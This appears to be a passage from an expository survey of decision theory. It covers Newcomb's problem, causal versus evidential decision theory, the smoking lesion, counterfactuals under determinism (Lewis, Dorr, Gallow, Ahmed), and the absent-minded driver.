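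A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and T did not carry the gene. People who inherit the gene also inherit a tendency towards scholarly life. The man would be somewhat happier as an academic than as a professional baseball player, whether or not he has the disease. But becoming an academic would be evidence that S was his father. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball to avoid that evidence. The man's choice affects how likely he and others should think it is that S was his father, but not who his father was.

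Nozick concluded that dominance reasoning is legitimate as long as the act does not influence the state, even if the act is evidence about the state. He also thought that anyone who offers a parallel case must also explain why Newcomb's problem seems harder, without giving a reason to answer it differently.

In his original essay, Nozick suggested that Newcomb's problem produces an illusion of influence. The million is in the box because the predictor believed that the agent would take one box, so any explanation of why it is there refers to the agent's act. In the case of the man choosing a career, by contrast, his choice plays no part in explaining who his father was. Someone may therefore keep feeling that the choice of boxes affects the contents, even after agreeing that it does not.

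A replica should make the illusion stronger, because the explanation then includes an act exactly like the agent's own. But Leslie and Carlsmith agree that the agent has no causal influence on the box, and they argue that a different relation can also guide choice. Nozick's account explains how someone could come to believe this by mistake, but it cannot show that the belief is false.

### Why the probabilities stay put

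In 1981, Lewis built the distinction between evidence and influence into CDT's formula. His formula weights each dependency hypothesis by the agent's unconditional credence, which is how strongly the agent now believes the hypothesis. Neal quotes Lewis's remark that it is essential to use these credences rather than credences conditional on the act.

These credences can still change while the agent deliberates. If it notices that it is leaning towards taking both boxes, it may become nearly sure that the opaque box is empty. It then expects much less money, but taking both boxes is still worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one.

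Lewis had already applied this reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma in 1979. He argued that a prisoner who takes the $1,000 gets $1,000 more than he would have got by declining it, because his choice does not affect whether he gets the million. Lewis thought this was true however alike the prisoners are, and however certain they are that they will decide alike. Leslie quotes the passage to reject it.

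Schmidtz and Wright point out that a prisoner can have different grounds for expecting his partner to match him. If they play many rounds, cooperating now may cause the partner to cooperate later, which is a reason to cooperate. If they play once and each separately makes the same choice by the same reasoning, cooperating achieves nothing.

An agent that is less sure of the causal facts must also consider a dependency hypothesis on which its choice will cause the box to be full or empty. Let c be the probability of this hypothesis. The gain from taking both boxes is then

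$1,000 − c × $1,000,000

which is positive only if c is below 1/1000. Schmidtz and Wright would accordingly take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no causal bearing on the contents, and one box if they could not rule it out. Causalists therefore recommend both boxes only to an agent that is nearly certain that the contents don't depend causally on its choice.

### The smoking lesion

Nozick's disease case is now more familiar in a version about smoking. Susan believes that smoking is strongly correlated with lung cancer, but only because a lesion tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. Susan would rather smoke, whether or not she is going to get cancer. Neal knows of nobody who thinks that, given these beliefs, she should abstain.

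If the pleasure of smoking is worth $1,000 to her and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000, the payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with cancer in place of the empty box. CDT recommends smoking, for the same reason it recommends taking both boxes. A simple application of EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

Evidentialists, who follow EDT, commonly answer with the tickle defence. They suppose that the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire for cigarettes, the "tickle", and that Susan can feel whether she has it. Once she notices the desire, she already has evidence of the lesion, and lighting the cigarette gives her no more. EDT therefore recommends smoking too.

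Neal doubts that this is why people find the answer obvious. He also describes a case in which there is no tickle to notice. Everyone wants to smoke, and interviews find no difference between the desires and beliefs of smokers and non-smokers. Everyone also knows that a randomized trial found the same cancer rates in people assigned to smoke and people assigned to abstain. Outside the trial, smokers still get cancer more often. The lesion must therefore affect which decision rule people use, perhaps by inclining them towards CDT. Susan then has no evidence about the lesion until she decides, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining.

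Ahmed thinks it absurd that a lesion could work like this. A realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation, and for them CDT and EDT would not disagree. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that all rational people use the correct rule, whatever lesions they have. Neal replies that in his story everyone knows about the correlation. He also thinks the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that people can think carefully for decades and still use a mistaken rule.

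He thinks Susan should smoke here too, though he allows that an evidentialist might disagree. Nearly everyone agrees about the original case, but that may be because they imagine that Susan can feel the desire. If so, the causalist cannot assume that they would also agree about a lesion she cannot detect before choosing.

### One prediction for everybody

Neal uses the lesion as the first step towards Newcomb's problem. His next case, the impersonal Newcomb problem, keeps the boxes, but the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. Let q now stand for the proportion of potential participants who would take one box. The predictor has estimated q by watching a sample of them choose. It puts the million in every opaque box if q is above one half, and in none if q is below. The participants know only that q is either R or 1 − R, where R is above one half.

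Suppose R is 0.8. A participant who starts by thinking the two values of q equally likely, and who regards herself as typical, should treat her own choice as evidence about the majority:

P(q = 0.8 | she takes one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, if she takes both boxes, she should be 80% confident that q is 0.2 and the opaque box is empty. Under EDT, the expected value of taking one box is $800,000, and that of taking both is $201,000. Under CDT, she should take both, because she cannot influence what the people in the sample did.

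In a population of 100,000, the results would be as follows.

| | People who take one box | People who take both |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.8 | 80,000 people get $1,000,000 each | 20,000 people get $1,001,000 each |
| q = 0.2 | 20,000 people get nothing | 80,000 people get $1,000 each |

In each row, the people who take both boxes are $1,000 richer than those who take one box. Neal observes that the people who take both still expect to be poor, while those who take one expect to be rich, because everyone treats their own choice as a sign of what the majority does.

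An evidentialist can compare the columns instead. Averaged over the two possible populations, people who take one box get $800,000 and people who take both get $201,000. This comparison may seem more useful because the participant doesn't know which population she belongs to. The causalist objects that her choice cannot move her from one row to the other.

### Prediction from categories

In Newcomb's problem itself, the predictor makes a separate prediction for each person. Neal shows how it could do so using only ordinary statistics, by sorting people into categories based on things like height, education and place of birth.

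In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which only 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. A predictor that always guesses the majority choice in a person's category is right about 89% of those who take both boxes but only 73% of those who take one. It can make these rates equal by guessing "one box" for everyone in the smaller category and for about 14% of the larger one, chosen at random. Both rates are then about 77%, far above the 50.05% at which EDT and CDT begin to give different answers. Under EDT, the expected value of taking one box is $770,000 and that of taking both is $231,000.

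A participant who can infer the prediction before choosing is no longer facing Newcomb's problem. Neal describes a story in which an oracle called Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. Before choosing, she can therefore infer that her opaque box is empty, so EDT also recommends taking both. To keep EDT and CDT in conflict, the predictor might use categories that people cannot place themselves in, such as ones based on gene variants or brain volume.

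Neal then asks what such a participant would do if she learned exactly how her choice was connected to the prediction. He imagines a town of Norwegians who have read *Peer Gynt* and Italians who have read *The Divine Comedy*. Perhaps one of these books inclines its readers to take one box, or perhaps the connection involves religion or skill at bowling. He thinks that if she knew the full explanation, she would clearly do best to take both boxes. Since this is true of every possible explanation, she should also take both when she doesn't know which one is correct.

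He suggests that people resist this conclusion because they have no clear picture of the causes. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found some support for this in the prisoner's dilemma, where some people cooperate when they don't know the other player's choice but would defect if they knew it, whatever it was. They called this "quasi-magical thinking". They also gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem with an invented computer program as the predictor, and 65% took one box. But the prizes were worth only about a dollar, so the result may be a poor guide to what people would do for a million.

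The philosopher John Pollock used similar reasoning about a predictor that relies on a gene. For $500, a participant can take a test that reveals which variant of the gene she has, and therefore what is in the box. Pollock thinks she would take both boxes whatever the result, so she should save the $500 and take both now. Ahmed replies that she faces different problems before and after the test. Her choice is evidence about the contents only before the test, so the rational act can change once she has the result.

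The attempt to win over evidentialists relies on the assumption that a reason for taking one box was never good if it would disappear once the participant knew the causal story. Evidentialists don't have to accept that assumption.

The argument is also harder to apply to an exact replica, because the agent at noon cannot be an exception to its own program in the way a person can be an exception to her category. Neal himself recommends that an agent take only one box if it may be the simulation. If the agent is certain that it is the later run, the causalist can still compare the shared program to the lesion, as a common cause of the choice and the contents of the box.

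### "Why ain'cha rich?"

When the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take one box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000. Someone who took one box and won the million can therefore raise the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection, asking causalists why they aren't rich if they're so smart.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early defenders of CDT, replied in the 1970s that if a good predictor rewards people for being irrational, irrational people will get rich. Most people who took both boxes would not have got a million by taking only one, because that box was empty. Everyone who took one box could have had another $1,000 by taking both. In the impersonal problem the taunt doesn't apply, because everyone who takes both boxes is richer than everyone who takes one.

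An economist who wrote to Gardner made the related point that the taunt compares the average payoffs of two groups, not the payoffs open to one individual. Nozick thought this didn't answer the main question of what probabilities an individual should use to calculate those payoffs.

A smoker who gets cancer can say that she has the lesion through no fault of her own. The agent at noon cannot say this so easily about its empty box, because the box is empty due to the same reasoning the agent is using now. The causalist can answer that the reasoning that led to a loss at nine may still be correct at noon, because by then the loss has already happened. Evidentialists will find that answer unsatisfying, since the agent knew all along that the two runs would reason alike.

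### How opinion divides

Nozick counted the views in the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the paradox. Eighty-nine favoured one box and 37 favoured both. The other 22 proposed some form of cheating or thought the problem was impossible or inconsistent.

More philosophers favour taking two boxes than one in Newcomb's problem. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, about 31% of 931 respondents accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 21% favoured one, and 47% gave some other answer. By 2020 both one-boxing and two-boxing had gained support, but among philosophers who chose between them, the share favouring two boxes had fallen from about 60% to 56%.

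These figures measure opinion and are not evidence for either answer. The people who wrote to the magazine were not a random sample of the public, and many philosophers first learned about the problem from teachers and textbooks that favoured one side.

### When the agent does not know who moves first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Meta-Newcomb problem, from 2001, removes the certainty that the predictor has already acted. The predictor may have filled the box on the basis of a prediction, as usual. Or it may be waiting to see what the agent does, in which case it will put in the million afterwards if the agent takes one box. It does each about half the time. A metapredictor, with an excellent record of foreseeing both the predictor's choices and the agent's, announces that one of the following is true:

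- The agent will take both boxes, and the predictor will move afterwards.
- The agent will take one box, and the predictor has already moved.

EDT recommends taking one box, since an agent can expect $1,000,000 from taking one and $1,000 from taking both. CDT's recommendation depends on c, the probability that the contents depend causally on the choice, which here is the probability that the predictor will move after the agent chooses. If the agent fully trusts the metapredictor, c equals the agent's confidence that it will take both boxes.

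| Agent's confidence that it will take both boxes | Gain from taking one box |
|---|---|
| 100% | $999,000 |
| 50% | $499,000 |
| 0.1% | $0 |
| 0% | −$1,000 |

An agent that expects to take both boxes should think that the predictor is waiting to see what it does, so it has a strong reason to take only one. But once it is certain that it will take one box, it should think that the predictor has already acted, so taking both is better by $1,000. Neither decision is stable. The agent could settle at 99.9% confidence that it will take one box, but CDT's formula values the two options equally at that point and so gives it no reason to prefer either.

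The instability depends on an extremely reliable metapredictor. If its announcements are wrong one time in a hundred, whichever way the agent chooses, even an agent certain that it will take one box must allow a 1% chance that the predictor is waiting. Taking one box is then better by $9,000 on average, so CDT recommends it whatever the agent expects to do.

In the original two-run case, an agent that may be the nine o'clock run is also unsure whether it is acting before or after the predictor. But whatever the agent chooses, one run takes place before ten and the other after, so its uncertainty doesn't change as it decides. CDT therefore gives a stable recommendation to take one box if the agent cares about the noon run's winnings.

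## Does the fixed past survive determinism?

The case for taking both boxes assumes that what happened at nine stays the same whatever the agent does at noon. Determinism makes that assumption harder to defend for any act, even if there is no replica or predictor and the agent knows exactly what time it is.

In a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time settle everything that happens later. Suppose our world is deterministic and a woman reads a sentence without blinking. The state of the world ten million years ago, together with the laws, already entailed that she would not blink. So if she had blinked, either the remote past or the laws would have been different.

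Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, turns the conflict into an argument with three premises:

1. If she had blinked, the remote past would have been exactly as it was.
2. If she had blinked, the laws of nature would still have held.
3. Anything that follows from what would have been true if she had blinked would also have been true.

Since the past and the laws entail that she did not blink, the premises imply that if she had blinked, she would not have blinked. Dorr looks for a false premise rather than accept this and decide that it makes no sense to ask what would have happened in a deterministic world. He thinks that would go too far, because people can work out what a row of dominoes would have done without first asking whether the laws are deterministic. Lewis rejects the premise about the laws, Dorr rejects the one about the past, and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow rejects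 the one about what follows. None of them relies on the backtracking reading of "if".

### Lewis's small miracle

On Lewis's account, if the woman had blinked, history would have been exactly the same until just before the blink. Then a small miracle would have occurred, perhaps the firing of a neuron in her brain that did not in fact fire, and everything afterward would have followed the usual laws. The firing counts as a miracle because it violates the laws of our world, but Lewis does not claim that she has the power to break a law of nature.

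His account fits the fourth view well. If an agent that took one box at noon had taken both, the miracle would have come shortly before noon, too late to affect the replica or the box.

The drawback of Lewis's account becomes clear when someone cares about the laws. Dorr imagines Frank, who has spent his career defending a deterministic theory that happens to be true. At a public debate, nobody gives him a glass of water. On Lewis's account, if somebody had, a miracle would have occurred, the theory would have been false, and Frank would have devoted his whole career to a mistake.

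This affects what Frank should do according to CDT. Suppose being right about the theory matters more to him than anything, and he usually buys ten lottery tickets when he leaves the house. If he expects to buy them again, he must think that his theory would have been false if he hadn't bought them. CDT then recommends buying them because he expects to. Dorr also imagines an opponent, Nancy, who comes to believe the theory but wishes it were false. For her, the best act is always the one she least expects to do, so she can never settle on anything.

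Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, uses bets adapted from Ahmed's to show what the problem could cost an agent. The agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever occurs.

| | No miracle | A miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

Bet A is plainly the one to take. But if the agent is going to take Bet A and win $10, then on Lewis's account taking Bet B would have required a miracle, so Bet B would have paid $11. If the agent is going to take Bet B and win $1, then taking Bet A would have required a miracle, so Bet A would have paid nothing. Bet B looks $1 better in both cases, so a follower of CDT takes it and wins $1 instead of $10.

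### Dorr's slightly different past

Dorr would hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. On his view, if the woman had blinked, the world would have been different all the way back, but only microscopically until shortly before the blink.

Lewis doubted that this was possible because small differences tend to grow into large ones, so a past that differed at all might have to differ a great deal. Dorr replies that in our best deterministic theories, a history can stay as close as we like to the actual one for as long as we like, if it starts close enough. The growth of small differences even supports his view, because it lets histories that were very close to ours diverge later. For each number on a roulette wheel, some history stays very close to ours until the wheel is spun, and then the ball lands on that number. The firing of neurons is probably just as sensitive, so a tiny difference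 long ago could lead to a blink now without changing anything in the history books.

Dorr considers the laws safer than the past because they are probably simple enough for people to believe in and build their lives around. A statement about the early universe that settled whether Frank had a glass of water would be far too long for anyone to grasp. The nearest equivalent to Frank is Lavinia, who has staked her career on the claim that the first million years of history, given the laws, entail that there will be no glass on her lectern during one debate. Dorr accepts that a glass of water there would have made her career a mistake. This is much easier to believe of Lavinia than of Frank, since she chose a claim about that lectern.

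Critics may object that if the past would have been different had the woman acted differently, her act must cause the past. Dorr denies that this kind of dependence is enough for causation, and points out that Lewis must deny it too. Lewis's miracle takes place slightly before the act, so he also has to say that the recent past would have been different, and he doesn't regard this as backward causation.

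Dorr's account gives little support for taking one box in the two-run case. If the agent had chosen differently, the past might have differed only enough to cause a stray fluctuation in the agent's hardware just before noon. The replica would then still have made the choice it actually made. Dorr's view of a mirror-symmetric universe is closer to Leslie's. Dorr is inclined to hold the initial symmetry fixed along with the laws because it is a simple truth. In that case, if we had acted differently, our doubles would have too.

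Gallow's payoffs also raise a problem for Dorr's account. Suppose Bet A now pays $10 if the universe began in a certain state and nothing if it did not, while Bet B pays $1 if it did and $11 if it did not. The agent is certain that the universe began in that state. On Dorr's account, the universe would have begun slightly differently if the agent had chosen the other bet. By the same reasoning as before, CDT recommends Bet B.

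Dorr can answer that nobody could be sure of anything so detailed about the first moments of the universe. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, are not persuaded by this kind of answer. Newcomb's problem is far-fetched too, and they think a correct decision theory would never advise anyone to bet against something they are nearly certain of.

### Gallow's way of keeping both

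The remaining option is to say that neither the past nor the laws would have been different. In *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), Schwarz observes that facts outside an agent's causal control can together entail a fact within it. The agent controls neither the past nor the laws, but together they entail its act, which it does control.

Gallow bases his account of conditionals on this gap. His model of the bet on a miracle has three variables: which bet the agent takes, whether there is a miracle, and how much the agent wins. The bet and the miracle both affect the winnings, but neither affects the other. To work out what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, Gallow changes the bet, leaves the miracle variable at "none" and recalculates the winnings. A separate model treats the initial state of the universe in the same way. CDT then recommends Bet A in both versions.

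Gallow has to reject the third premise. According to him, if the agent had taken the other bet, there would have been no miracle, and the universe would have begun just as it did. But those two claims together entail that the agent did not take the other bet. Each is what an ordinary speaker would say, but no single possible history in which the agent takes the other bet fits both. Someone who thinks of an option as a complete way the world might have gone will find this hard to accept.

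### A bet on what the past determined

In Ahmed's best-known case, from *Causal Decision Theory is false*, how much money the agent gets depends on the same fact about the past that determines what she does. Billy has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition, P, written on it, and he offers Suzie a choice of two bets.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Suzie wins $10 | Suzie loses $1 |
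| Bet 2 | Suzie wins $1 | Suzie loses $10 |

P is the proposition that the past determined Suzie to take Bet 2. In the exact version, she takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is then the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, and the actual laws of nature together determine that she now lowers her hand. Suzie believes in determinism and believes she is free to choose.

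If she takes Bet 1, the past did not determine her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out before she chooses, so EDT recommends Bet 2.

CDT recommends Bet 1. Let p be the probability that Suzie gives to P. Nothing she does now has any causal influence on the state of the world in 10 million BC, and on Lewis's account that state would have been the same whichever bet she took. CDT therefore uses the same p for both:

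Bet 1: p × $10 − (1 − p) × $1

Bet 2: p × $1 − (1 − p) × $10

Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 for every value of p. If Suzie is certain that she will take Bet 1, p is zero, and she calculates that she will lose $1 but would have lost $10 on Bet 2. A bookmaker could repeat the offer and take $1 from her every time.

Ahmed adds that on Lewis's account, Bet 1 amounts to a bet against the laws of nature. In the histories that Lewis would have Suzie consider, Bet 1 pays $10 only if a miracle occurs, and Suzie is certain that none will.

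Ahmed's case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where many people are content to take both boxes. He thinks his case is more damaging to CDT for two reasons. First, everyone he had asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, including the causalists, who insisted that CDT must somehow agree. Second, many sensible people believe in determinism, while few believe in infallible predictors.

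Strict determinism isn't essential either. Suppose the laws make some proposition about the remote past 20% likely if Suzie takes the first of two bets and 80% likely if she takes the second. The first bet wins $3 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if it is true and loses $3 if it is false. The first is $2 better in each case, so CDT recommends it. But taking the first bet loses 20 cents on average, while taking the second gains 20 cents.

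### What the causalists give up

A causalist might delete two of the four cells in Ahmed's table, since Suzie knows that she cannot win $10 or lose $10. That leaves a $1 loss from Bet 1 and a $1 gain from Bet 2, so Bet 2 is obviously better. Ahmed replies that CDT requires all four cells, because the value of Bet 1 under CDT depends partly on what would happen if Suzie took it in a world where P is true. He argues that anyone who refuses to consider that case has already abandoned CDT.

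The philosopher James Joyce has suggested that cases of this kind are not genuine decisions. If so, CDT does not give bad advice in them, but this defense may make CDT less useful. As Ahmed says, if nobody can face a genuine decision under determinism, any evidence for determinism is evidence that CDT does not apply to people like us.

In *Fixing the Past and the Laws* (EDC, ch. 5), Schwarz doubts that Suzie should take Bet 2. He thinks Ahmed's telling of the story makes that answer look better than it is. If P just means that the past causes Suzie to lower her hand, she can arguably make it false by raising her hand, and CDT will then agree with Ahmed. The method of payment also matters, because Billy cannot inspect the year 10 million BC and would presumably look at her hand to decide what to pay. Her winnings would then depend causally on whether she lowers her hand, and CDT would again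 recommend lowering it.

The word "actual" can also mislead. Schwarz imagines a bet that everything is just as it actually is, which seems impossible to lose. But if the agent had bet the other way, at least one thing would not have been as it actually is, so the opposite bet seems to win.

To avoid these problems, Schwarz removes the bookmaker. Suzie now has a strong preference that the world ten thousand years ago was in one of the states that lead to her lowering her hand, and she also enjoys raising it. This case looks to him like Newcomb's problem. The past state would be good news, but she has no control over it, so she may as well raise her hand. His intuition is weak, however. On his preferred answer, which protects CDT by leaving Suzie without advice, there is no fact about what she should do, because supposing that she acts otherwise isn't well defined for propositions of this kind.

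He finds a related case of Ahmed's more troubling. A scientist is nearly certain that a deterministic theory is true. She must either endorse or deny it in print, and she cares only about being right. On Lewis's account, denying it can never turn out worse than endorsing it. Suppose the theory is true. If she had chosen differently, a miracle would have made it false. So if she endorses it, denying it would also have been correct, and if she denies it, endorsing it would also have been wrong. CDT therefore permits her to deny a theory she firmly believes.

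Williamson and Sandgren designed law-abiding CDT for this case. They suggest two ways to stop the laws from varying with the scientist's choice. One is to let her consider impossible worlds, where the past and the laws are the same as ours but she does what they rule out. The other is to read her statement as being about the actual world's laws, so that the laws of other worlds don't affect whether she is right. Either way, if she is 99% confident of the theory, endorsing it has a 99% chance of being right and denying it has a 1% chance.

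The repair doesn't solve the problem in Suzie's case. If the past and the laws are held fixed, her choice doesn't affect whether P is true, and Bet 1 is still $9 better. Gallow's approach leads to the same result if it holds P fixed. Williamson and Sandgren agree that Bet 1 is the wrong choice, so they add a second rule, which they call selective CDT. When the agent evaluates an act, it ignores any outcome that it knows would violate the actual laws and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add to one. The agent therefore ignores the $10 win for Bet 1, which gives it a value of −$1, and the $10 loss for Bet 2, which gives it a value of $1.

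This gets Suzie her dollar, but it abandons the assumption that P has the same probability whichever act she is considering, and that assumption made taking both boxes look secure. The new rule may also change the answer in the two-run case. Suppose the agent knows it is a deterministic machine, starting at noon in exactly the state its replica was in at nine, with the same inputs. Taking both boxes after the replica took one would then violate the laws of nature. If the agent has to ignore that outcome, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. Whether the rule requires this depends on how much of the set-up we include in each state of the world.

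In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga asks whether someone who cares only about the truth must affirm a deterministic theory she is confident in, and whether she must take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Causalists want to answer yes to both, but many existing decision theories don't support both answers. Fusco (2023) defends causal decision theory (CDT) against this challenge by appealing to the resemblance between laws and predictors, and to the way CDT's advice can shift as an agent makes up its mind.

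### Does dependence amount to control?

A version of CDT built on Dorr's conditionals recommends Bet 2. If Suzie lowered her hand, the remote past would have been one that led to her lowering it, and P would be true. This is the opposite of the fourth view's claim about the past, and it raises the question of whether Suzie controls what happened in 10 million BC.

Schwarz doesn't see why P should count in favour of Suzie lowering her hand, since lowering it would not make P true and we could not praise her for bringing P about. Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, proposes that we think of a decision as a choice between roads that were separate all along, rather than as the fork in a single road that we usually imagine. The differences between the roads' earlier stretches are normally microscopic and of no interest to anyone, but Suzie has bet on one of them.

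If Ahmed is right, we need some other explanation of why people seem able to affect the future and not the past. The philosopher of physics David Albert looks for one in statistical mechanics, which explains how large systems behave by how their particles probably behave. He holds fixed the laws, the present large-scale state of the world, and the hypothesis that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, or disorder. He then asks what would probably be true if a small part of the present, such as the position of someone's hand, were different. Given the low-entropy beginning and the footprints, photographs and memories that exist now, the past they record would probably have been much the same. No similar condition on the end of the universe restricts the future, so a small difference now can make a large difference later.

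Events that left no records are not protected in this way. Suppose that Atlantis existed but left no large-scale trace. Dorr notes that on the approach Albert shares with Barry Loewer, it would then be probable that if someone had raised an arm, Atlantis would never have existed. Hardly any of the microscopic histories that fit the present evidence contain a city that vanished without trace. Ours would be one of the few that do, but if the present had been even slightly different, it would most likely have come from a history without Atlantis. Dorr avoids this result by holding fixed the whole approximate course of history. Albert and Loewer don't, because they would rather not build the direction of time into their account of conditionals.

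This would be a strange sort of control. A woman who wanted Atlantis to have existed could have no evidence that it did, and she could not choose an act to bring that about. Whether she raised her arm or kept it down, Atlantis would not have existed if she had done the opposite.

The philosopher Alison Fernandes offers a more general reply to the worry that we control the past, based on a link between causation and deliberation. On her account, taking an umbrella causes a person to stay dry if deciding to take it for that purpose gives her adequate grounds to believe that she will. Fernandes argues that when people deliberate properly, their decisions are never evidence for the past outcomes they seek. Suzie's case is a hard test of this claim, because she decides to lower her hand for the sake of winning on P, and her decision gives her conclusive grounds to believe P. Fernandes must therefore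 either find some fault in Suzie's deliberation or allow that Suzie causes P.

Price's *The practical arrow* traces the asymmetry partly to agents themselves. Earlier and later events can be evidence for each other, since footprints are a sign of an earlier walk and a walk is a sign of later footprints. A passive observer who lived inside a body and predicted its movements could use both kinds of evidence without ever feeling in control of anything.

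In Price's example, people who grew up in Berlin tend to crave a certain doughnut. Someone who hopes that a woman is a Berliner may hope that she picks that doughnut. But it would be senseless for her to pick it in order to have grown up in Berlin, because people who chose doughnuts for that reason would soon ruin the correlation. If parents decide to raise a child in Berlin, however, the child still tends to develop the craving. Price's explanation is that we deliberate before we act, so a choice replaces the usual earlier causes of an event but leaves its connections to later events intact. He can imagine agents acting in a virtual world where physical processes run in the opposite direction to their own, and there influence would run in the agents' direction rather than the world's.

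This works for the doughnut case, but Suzie's choice cannot break the connection with P in the same way. Even if she decides on a whim, the state of the world in 10 million BC led to that whim. Price and Peter Menzies had earlier proposed that one thing causes another when the two remain correlated even if an agent directly controls the first. Ahmed points out that by this standard, Suzie's act causes the remote past, and CDT recommends Bet 2 after all. He thinks that a theory on which every act causes all of its own determining causes is no longer a theory of causation. But he invites anyone who disagrees to conclude that, if CDT is true, everything we do causally influences the distant past.

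Leslie's rule that an act does not settle its own causes would mean that Suzie has no influence over P. But her act guarantees P as firmly as Leslie's throw guarantees that his double throws. Suzie can also aim at the result she wants and be sure of getting it, unlike the woman who hopes for Atlantis.

She can select very little about the past, though. By lowering her hand, she ensures that the world in 10 million BC was in one of the countless states that lead to her lowering it, but she can't select which one. Nearly everything people care about in the past, such as whether a great-grandfather was kind, is the same whether she raises or lowers her hand.

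## How should belief be divided between the times one might occupy?

In the two-run case, halfing and thirding both give the agent a probability of one half of being the nine o'clock run. The two rules give different probabilities when chance determines how many runs there are, and the difference is stranger when the number depends on the agent's own choice.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997) describes a man in a bar who is planning his midnight drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to take the second exit off the highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he misses both exits he will end up at a motel, worth 1. He knows he is absent-minded. When he comes to an exit, he won't remember whether he has already passed one, so he can't tell whether it is the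 first or the second. He must therefore plan to do the same thing at both exits.

If his only options are always leaving and always driving on, leaving gives him 0 and driving on gives him 1, so he plans to drive on. Then he reaches an exit. Under his plan, it is equally likely to be either one, so leaving now looks worth 2 on average, and he wants to change his mind. Yet he has learned nothing, since he always knew he would reach an exit, and he wants the same things as before. If he does resolve to leave, his reasoning reverses again. He would have left at the first exit, so this must be the first, and he should drive on.

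He can do better by leaving it to chance. Suppose he drives on with probability p at each exit, randomising afresh each time. From the bar, the plan is worth

p × (1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 5/4.

Whether he still wants to follow the best plan when he reaches an exit depends on how likely he thinks it is to be the first. In 300 trips on this plan, he reaches the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times, so thirding gives the first exit a probability of 300/500, or 3/5. Halfing divides each trip's probability equally among the exits it reaches. A third of the trips end at the first exit and the rest reach both, so halfing gives the first exit 1/3 plus half of 2/3, which is 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein define both rules and find both reasonable, though they work mainly with thirding.

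A driver who follows CDT asks what would happen if he acted differently at this exit alone and kept to his plan at any other. If he is at the first exit and drives on, his expected payoff is 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2.

| | Leave now | Drive on now |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5 | 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5 |
| Halfing | 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 4 = 4/3 | 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 |

With thirding, he is indifferent between exiting and driving on, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. With halfing, he would rather drive on. If he then adjusts his plan and his beliefs together, he settles on driving on about 74% of the time. That plan is worth about 1.316, slightly less than the 1.333 he would have got by keeping the original plan.

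Thirding's success here is no accident of the payoffs. For any value of p, CDT with thirding values driving on above leaving by

(4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

The top line is the rate at which the plan's value rises as p increases. The bottom line is the number of exits he can expect to reach. Thirding weights each exit by how often he reaches it, so the effects of acting differently at one exit at a time add up to the effect of slightly changing the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that when the same decision may arise more than once, the best plan always passes this test, provided the agent treats its behaviour on the other occasions as fixed.

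### Where he is depends on what he does

Decision theory normally treats the state of the world as independent of the act. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the state "being at the second exit" breaks this rule, because the driver can be there only if he drove on at the first. If he is resolved to leave, he can therefore infer that he is at the first exit and has not already driven past it.

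He goes wrong if he considers a new plan for both exits without letting his belief about his location change. Suppose he starts with the best plan and the thirding probability of 3/5. If he now imagines driving on with probability q at this exit and any later one, the value appears to be

3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q)

This is highest when q is 1/3, where it equals 9/5, compared with 8/5 for keeping his plan. So he now wants to leave far more often than he decided in the bar. But the calculation still uses a 2/5 probability that he has already passed the first exit, while assuming that he drives past an exit with a probability of only 1/3. The only plan he would not want to change by this reasoning is to leave with probability 5/9, and its expected payoff, calculated from the bar, is only 32/27, or about 1.19.

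A follower of EDT can avoid the mistake by letting the probability of each kind of trip depend on the plan he is considering. If he also uses halfing, each kind of trip has the same probability as it did when he was planning at the bar, so his expected payoff is again 4p − 3p². He treats a higher probability of exiting as evidence that he has not already passed an exit. The CDT driver reaches the same plan but does not use that evidence, because nothing he does now can change whether he has already passed the first exit.

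CDT can still produce strange numbers when a driver is not yet following the best plan, a case that *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) considers. If he is resolved to leave, he knows he is at the first exit. CDT evaluates driving on as a one-time departure from his resolution, so he would leave at the next exit and get home for a payoff of 4. No plan can guarantee that payoff, because he cannot plan to act differently at the two exits. The figure is a good reason to give up his resolution, but it is a poor estimate of what he would get from a new one.

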